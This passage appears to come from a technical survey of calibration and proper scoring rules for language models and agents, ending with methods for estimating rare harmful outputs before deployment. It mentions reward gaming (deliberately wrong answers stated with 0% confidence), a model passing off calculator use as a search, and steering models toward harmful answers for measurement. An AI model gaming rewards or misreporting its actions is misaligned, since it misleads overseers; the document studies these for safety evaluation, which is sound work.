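The trivia-only version was calibrated on trivia, but its estimates for other tasks were mostly too low. Training on those tasks helped a lot. On GSM8K, the only set new to both versions, the wider training improved the ranking but turned underconfidence into overconfidence. (The Brier scores on GSM8K look better than they should because the model got most questions wrong, so low estimates usually scored well.) So we can't count on the direction of the error staying the same on a new task.

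A P(IK) estimator might only learn how hard questions are in general, rather than which ones its own model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. The estimators were somewhat better at predicting their own model's success than the other's. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a source that answered the question or a useful hint for a mathematics problem, although the training questions included neither.

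### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

P(IK) is a number read from inside the model. Reinforcement learning can instead train the confidence that a model writes next to its answer, where users can see it. According to Hathidara, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) does this for answers to single questions, using a Brier reward.

Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) estimator predicts the success of answers that already exist, but a model under reinforcement learning also controls the answer. If the Brier reward were the only reward, the model could write an obviously wrong answer, assign it 0% confidence, and get the full reward every time.

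The obvious fix is to add a point for being right. With an honest confidence, an answer that has probability $p$ of being right then earns an expected

$$p + 1 - p(1 - p) = 1 + p^2.$$

This increases with $p$, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

The same fix fails for the log reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, earns an expected 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns exactly 0. A larger bonus for right answers helps with that question, but because the log reward has no lower limit, a deliberate mistake still earns a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is low enough. Giving the log reward a lower limit would allow a large enough bonus to work.

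### Passages that support good forecasts

To reward the confidence of each claim in a long passage separately, a developer would have to find and check every claim. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring the probabilities that a reader of the passage gives to the possible answers to a related question. The model counts as calibrated if the reader's probabilities are calibrated. The passage can express doubt in any form, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" or "I am uncertain whether", as long as the reader can turn it into a good forecast.

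They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. In the first, they turned TriviaQA questions into requests for a paragraph on the subject. The model wrote many paragraphs for each request, and a stronger language model summarised them into one, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the summary would give roughly those percentages. Fine-tuning on the summaries taught the model to write such paragraphs directly. In effect, this puts something like the model's semantic confidence into words, so a user no longer has to sample many answers to find it.

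The second step was reinforcement learning, where the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the first step. Human readers would have been too slow, so two trained models were used instead. One listed the possible answers mentioned in the passage, and the other gave each a probability. The log reward doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes here, because the question and its right answer are fixed before the model writes anything.

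Band and colleagues tested the resulting model with both human and simulated readers, and told them to ignore their own knowledge of the subject. The readers' forecasts had a much lower ECE, and were at least as accurate, when they used this model's text rather than text from a version trained by reinforcement learning only to be accurate. That comparison is somewhat one-sided, because the other version had no training in expressing doubt. The reinforcement learning step also improved both ECE and accuracy over the fine-tuned model it started from, which is a more informative comparison. The confidences covered a wide range, so the model wasn't just stating its average accuracy every time.

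The improvement in calibration carried over to science and biomedical questions, tested with simulated readers, and to biographies of 500 people. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims and compared them with Wikipedia, and the confidences in individual claims were reasonably well calibrated. The model trained only on the summaries was also more accurate on biographies than the version trained for accuracy, but Band and colleagues attribute this to its less precise claims. Vague claims are easier to get right, so neither ECE nor accuracy measures how much a reader learns from the biographies.

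### Training an agent to forecast its own result

Whether an agent has succeeded is known only at the end of the task, so Hathidara uses the final result to score the agent's confidence at every step. At each step, his agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5, writes an action and then a number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. Its tasks were household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and shopping in a simulated online shop (WebShop).

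He first trained it on recorded attempts by the untrained agent. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the final result from a single step. The last row shows how well the trained agent's stated confidence predicted that result after he subtracted what a simple model could predict from the step number and output length.

| Predictor of success | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
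| Stated confidence, before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Low token entropy, before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Low token entropy, after training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

After training, token entropy was no longer the better predictor in any of the three settings. In ALFWorld, average token entropy had fallen from 0.145 to 0.025. Developers who monitor agents by token entropy would therefore need to recheck that signal after any further reinforcement learning.

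Some of the improvement in stated confidence came from learning the format, because the untrained agent often left out its confidence and Hathidara counted each missing value as 50%. On the steps where it stated one, its AUROC was already 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successful steps.

In both games, the step number and output length predicted the result better than the trained confidence did. Successful attempts stop when they reach the goal, while failed ones tend to go on longer, so later steps mostly belong to failures. An agent could get a high AUROC just by lowering its confidence with each step. That confidence would be accurate but not very useful, because the step count is already available.

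### Calibration in live attempts

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld. In each of 120 rounds, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks, and the reward combined success with a Brier reward for the confidence at each step. The table shows two of the four versions he tried, along with a control that rewarded success and correct format but not calibration.

| | Untrained | Control | Brier with spread term | Brier with dispersion term |
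|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20.1% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Average confidence | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.161 | 0.085 |
| ECE | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.115 | 0.054 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.790 |
| AUROC, first three steps, same task only | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.661 |

Calibration improved greatly, while the agent solved about as many tasks as before. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Always stating that success rate as the confidence would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the four trained agents. In the first three steps, about 20% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the trained agents' Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157 were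 slightly better than the roughly 0.16 from always stating that rate.

None of the four versions used a pure Brier reward. The "spread term" adds $0.1 \times 4c(1 - c)$ to keep the confidence away from 0 and 100%. This makes the reward improper, because the confidence with the highest expected reward becomes

$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4},$$

which is 14% for a hopeless attempt and 86% for a certain success. This probably explains most of the remaining error in that version, whose average confidence was 16%. The dispersion term instead rewards confidences that differ from the average for the same task, and the agents trained with it had about half the ECE.

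The agent also got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, even at the first step of an attempt, where its confidence had barely varied before training. But among attempts at the same task, it didn't clearly get better at predicting which would succeed. The training may teach the agent to recognise the task rather than track how a particular attempt is going, because if all six attempts at a task fail, low confidence is the best response at every step of all six. The comparison within tasks also relies on little data, since only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successes and failures.

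In TextWorld, the same-task AUROC for the first three steps did rise by 0.07. Hathidara couldn't determine whether the calibration reward caused this or whether the agent just stated its confidence more consistently. This kind of training could help a user decide whether to attempt a task, but it is much less useful for judging whether the current attempt has gone wrong.

He also compared six rewards on recorded WebShop attempts, including the Brier, logarithmic and improper rewards from the first table. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.820 to 0.882 and were statistically indistinguishable. Properness may still matter, because an improper reward mainly distorts the values of the confidences, which AUROC ignores.

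### Scoring a sequence of estimates

An agent that states its chance of success at every step produces a series of forecasts about one event. Evaluators often reduce this series to one number, such as the average or the last value, and score that. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) shows that this can reward dishonest estimates.

Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success at the start, and after the first step the chance is either 80% or 20%. In the good case, honest estimates of 50% and 80% average 65%. If the agent says 100% instead of 80%, the average rises to 75%, which is closer to the true 80%. The expected squared error of the average falls from 0.183 to 0.163, so exaggerating improves the agent's score. Scoring only the last estimate avoids this, but then the earlier estimates don't count.

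Their Trajectory Proper Score scores every estimate separately and takes a weighted sum:

$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y).$$

Here $F_t$ is the estimate at step $t$, $Y$ is the final result, $S$ is any proper score, such as the Brier or log reward, and the weights $w_t$ are positive numbers fixed in advance. By default, earlier steps count more. In a four-step attempt, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected score is highest only if each estimate equals the true probability of success given everything that has happened up to that step. The proof applies the single-forecast argument at each step, which works even though the steps depend on one another. In the two-step example with equal weights, exaggerating raises the expected squared error from 0.205 to 0.225.

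Raghu and colleagues tried the score on an agent built on Gemma 4 31B, using 201 attempts at customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench. The agent mostly stated a 90%, 95% or 100% chance of success. Rescaling these estimates with known results lowered the AUROC by only 0.010 but improved the log version of the score by 5.67 nats. The rescaled estimates were only 0.008 nats better than always stating the average success rate. So the agent's original estimates were far too high, and even the rescaled estimates contained almost no information about which attempts would succeed.

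Much of the size of the improvement comes from the log reward. The penalty for 95% confidence in a failed attempt is 3.0 nats, so an average change of 5.67 nats must come largely from confidences at or very near 100%. The penalty at exactly 100% would be infinite, so the result depends on where the software caps it. In the Brier version, the penalty for any estimate is at most one point.

### Training models to follow stated probabilities

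Baldelli and colleagues trained models to generate random numbers from a named distribution. The labels took almost no effort to produce because a formula gives the right probabilities.

Two methods can train a model to follow stated probabilities. The first computes the right probability for each next token and uses it as the target. For example, if the model should answer 7 with a probability of 20%, 12 with 30% and 15 with 50%, and each digit is a token, the target for the first token is 20% for "7" and 80% for "1". The second method draws random answers from the distribution and trains on them with ordinary log loss. When compared, both worked about equally well, though the second needed about ten times as many updates. Log loss can therefore teach a model to follow stated probabilities if the training text contains the right frequencies.

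The effect on other tasks was mixed:

- When asked to name something at random, such as a city, 8 of the 12 models gave more varied answers. With the first method, the share of distinct answers from Gemma 3 4B rose from 7% to 49%. It fell in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.
- When asked to write multiple-choice questions with the right answer spread evenly over A to D, most models did so more evenly. But with the first method, seven models produced fewer questions in a usable format.
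- On a benchmark that rewards answers for being both varied and good, 8 of the 12 models improved. GPT-OSS-20B became more varied but its score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 with the first method.

Baldelli and colleagues distinguish this from calibration about what a model knows. A model can learn to simulate a die perfectly and still be overconfident about history. They didn't test whether this training makes a model's confidence in its factual answers better calibrated.

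### Missing labels and new tasks

Proper rewards on truth or success work only where someone can determine the outcome. Trivia questions have answer keys and text games have built-in goals, but a business plan or a new scientific argument may have no reliable label until years later, if ever.

A developer could use a grader, such as another language model, but the training would then calibrate confidence to the grader's verdicts. Suppose half of an agent's solutions are correct, and the grader accepts all of those along with 20% of the wrong ones. If the agent can't tell its solutions apart, it maximizes its expected Brier reward by reporting 60% confidence, although it is right only half the time. Further training on the same verdicts would not correct this.

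Unfinished attempts cause a similar problem. Raghu and colleagues ran 500 WebShop attempts and excluded 192 because the agent's output was malformed. Of the other 308, 145 reached the step limit without a result. Counting those as failures raised the average log score from −0.816 to −0.657, although the agent hadn't changed. It also made the best estimate the probability that the agent succeeds within the step limit. That may be what a user wants to know, but it is lower than the probability that the agent would succeed with more time.

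Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, try to reduce the need for labels. They fine-tune chat models on questions with known answers, and adjust the training loss so that predictions on other, unlabelled questions become less concentrated. This makes sense when a model is known to be overconfident, as most chat models are. But the unlabelled part of the loss always favours less confidence, so it isn't a proper score, and Jin and colleagues note that by itself it could go too far. Without labels, one can't tell when confidence has reached the right level.

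Proper rewards also guarantee calibration, at best, only on the distribution of cases used in training. Jin and colleagues were motivated by the problem that a temperature fitted on one set of questions often doesn't work on another, and Kadavath and colleagues' estimators had the same problem despite much more elaborate training. Band and colleagues' model transferred better, from trivia to biomedical questions, but they could show this only because the biomedical questions also had known answers.

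Checking calibration in a new setting takes far fewer labels than training it does. With 400 labelled cases at a stated confidence of 50%, the standard error of the measured success rate is 2.5 percentage points, so an error of ten points would be obvious. This check is impossible for tasks that nobody can grade.

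## What does average calibration say about rare, severe outcomes?

Measures of calibration average over many cases, so an event that happens in one case out of 10,000 gets almost no weight. If the event is an agent deleting a company's only backup, it may matter more than the other 9,999 cases together.

Log loss is also an average. Take any event that a text either contains or doesn't, with true probability $p$ and probability $q$ under the model. The model's extra loss per text is the KL divergence between the true distribution $P$ over whole texts and the model's distribution $Q$. It is never smaller than the divergence for the event alone:

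$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \;\ge\; p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

A low excess loss therefore limits the model's error on every event, but the limit is very loose for rare ones. Suppose each text records one action by an agent, 1 action in 10,000 destroys data, and the model gives this a probability of 1 in a million. The right-hand side is then about 0.00036 nats, which is the model's entire excess loss if it is accurate in every other respect. This is too small to notice in a training curve, and about the same as the loss from giving a fair coin flip a probability of 48.7% instead of 50%. Over 100,000 actions, the model's probability implies an average of 0.1 destructive actions, while the true average is 10.

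When both probabilities are small and $r = p/q$, the extra loss is approximately

$$p\left(\ln r - 1 + \frac{1}{r}\right),$$

so the cost of a hundredfold error is proportional to how often the event happens. The harm it does appears nowhere in the formula. The loss would be the same if the rare action added a blank line to a file.

The harm matters to anyone deciding whether to use the agent. Suppose each action saves $10 and destroyed data costs $500,000. The model's forecast implies an expected damage of $0.50 per action, which makes the agent look well worth using, but the true expected damage is $50 per action.

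### Why the ECE misses the error

With bins of width 0.1, all 100,000 forecasts fall in the lowest bin. The average confidence there is 0.000001 and the event's frequency is 0.0001, so the ECE is about 0.0001. The best-calibrated base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests had errors of around 0.02, about two hundred times larger. On a reliability diagram, the right forecast and the wrong one would both appear at the origin. Kadavath and colleagues could see overconfidence near 0% in True/False judgements only because it was much larger than this.

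Bins with equal numbers of forecasts don't help, since the gap is just as small in each bin. The Brier score gets worse by only about 0.00000001. Comparing the expected number of events with the observed number, 0.1 against 10, is more informative, but it requires enough cases for some events to occur.

### How many trials a check takes

If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

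$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed if no event occurs | Trials needed if one event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Even 30,000 trials without an event are compatible with ten events in the next 100,000 actions. To show that a deployment should average fewer than one event, a developer would need about three times as many event-free trials as the deployment has actions.

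The trials also have to resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a large test built from past conversations. OpenAI removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of unwanted behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

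Taking more samples doesn't correct errors caused by differences between a simulation and real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

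### The unlimited penalty for zero

Log loss has a safeguard against ignoring rare events because it has no upper limit. A model with the lowest possible expected loss never assigns zero probability to anything that can happen.

However, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the error. If the model lowered its probability of data destruction from 1 in a million to 1 in a trillion, its extra loss would rise from 0.00036 to 0.0017 nats per text.

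The safeguard also works only if the event appears in the training text. In a million texts, a one-in-10,000 event should appear about 100 times, and each time the loss penalises a probability that is too low. An event with a true probability of one in ten million has a 90% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the only part of the training loss that depends directly on the model's probability for the event, $q$, is $-\ln(1-q)$ per text, which is lowest at $q = 0$. Training then pushes $q$ towards zero, if only slightly, whatever the true rate is.

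A model may still give a sensible probability to an event it has never seen, by generalising from similar ones, but the training loss doesn't measure whether it does. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't help much either, since it gives the total probability of unseen events without showing how much of it belongs to dangerous ones.

Training has a similar weakness when the rare event is the model's own behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a deployed system may handle many more inputs than it saw in training. If a behaviour must never happen, we can't rely on training to make it rare enough.

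### Estimating rare outputs directly

A language model's probability of writing one exact text is easy to compute, but its probability of writing anything harmful is a sum over a huge number of texts and prompts, so researchers have to estimate it. Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied a simple version of the problem. They asked how often small transformers with one, two or four layers would rank a particular token first when given random inputs. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words.

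The target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which the researchers measured with 4.3 billion samples per distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution $g$ that makes the target more common, then correct for the change by weighting each success by how much less likely the input was originally:

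$$P_{x\sim p}(\text{target}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\left[\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{target}]\right].$$

One method changes the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a guided random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.

The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal state, without needing to find an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records this state for 65,000 ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make over four billion artificial states, and counts how many would produce the target. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

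To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate. It is based on a proper scoring rule, like log loss and squared error, but it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The table shows what each score charges for an estimate that is a hundred times too low.

| True probability | Squared error | Log loss | Itakura–Saito loss |
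|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.036 | 94 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00036 | 94 |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻¹² | 0.0000036 | 94 |

So a proper score doesn't have to neglect rare events.

The average losses of the methods were as follows.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
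| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. A method whose estimates were always ten times too high would score 1.40. Many raw estimates were zero, which makes this loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody would have those probabilities in practice, so the scores overstate how accurate the methods would be.

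They remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when inputs that produce the rare output are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### When underestimates cost more

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested the same models and inputs with a method that splits a rare event into stages. For example, a chance of 1 in a billion is the product of nine chances of 1 in 10. They keep the internal states that come closest to producing the target, make varied copies of them, and repeat until some copies produce it. The copies follow a distribution fitted to ordinary states, and a poor fit in the tails caused some severe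 underestimates.

They also introduced a family of proper scores that stay finite when an estimate is zero and let the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, the staged method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the staged method because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition, although it is less accurate overall.

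### Harmful answers from larger models

Single tokens from random inputs are very different from the outputs people worry about. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often five safety-trained models would give a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

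To avoid taking so many samples, they altered the model's internal state to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from this unsafe version, and reweighted the answers. They report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and that the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. But their reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, which would contain about one harmful answer at that rate, so the comparison is noisy for the rarest events.

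*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that importance sampling can also fail without warning if the altered model misses one way the event happens. Suppose a model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 0.00009 and another kind with probability 0.00001. The altered model gives the second kind half the time, but the first kind only once in a million. A run of 500 samples will nearly always miss the first kind and estimate the total probability at about 0.00001, which is ten times too low. If the first kind appears once, its weight of 90 raises the estimate to 0.18. The estimates average to the correct value over many runs, even though almost every run is badly wrong.

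### Forecasting from smaller samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a test that produced none. They used each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every answer in the test is harmless, these probabilities show how close the worst queries came to producing that behaviour.

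Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only the top $1/n$ of queries reach. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under certain conditions

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted them to the ten highest values in the test. For example, suppose $Q$ is 1 in a million for the top 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, for ten times as many queries. If it keeps falling at this rate, the worst query in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

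They tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten.

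Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because this takes only one run of the model. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues checked the method over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect it to extend to billions of queries but couldn't test that. The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. If users phrase their requests differently from the test queries, the worst cases could be very different.

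Angell and colleagues also used their own estimates as elicitation probabilities and accurately predicted the worst risk on unseen queries. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. They split the rewordings at random, so both sets would have contained versions of the same requests.

### From answers to actions

Newer methods try to rely less on altered models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model but devotes more of its sampling to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models, including two frontier systems, would consume extreme amounts of resources.

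Finding realistic examples of a rare behaviour is still difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for doing this on behaviours simple enough for a text pattern to detect, such as swearing or switching language. None of the methods both found examples efficiently and reproduced how often the different forms of the behaviour occur.

Agents make importance sampling harder because they act over many turns. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers, but their formula for conversations multiplies the weights from all the turns. If the weight doubled at each of 20 turns, it would grow by a factor of about a million, and a few samples could dominate the estimate.

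OpenAI instead simulated agents directly, using 120,000 records of its employees' coding sessions and a language model that imitated the tools' responses. Even if the simulation were perfect and a destructive action never occurred in it, 120,000 independent trials could rule out only rates above about 1 in 40,000.
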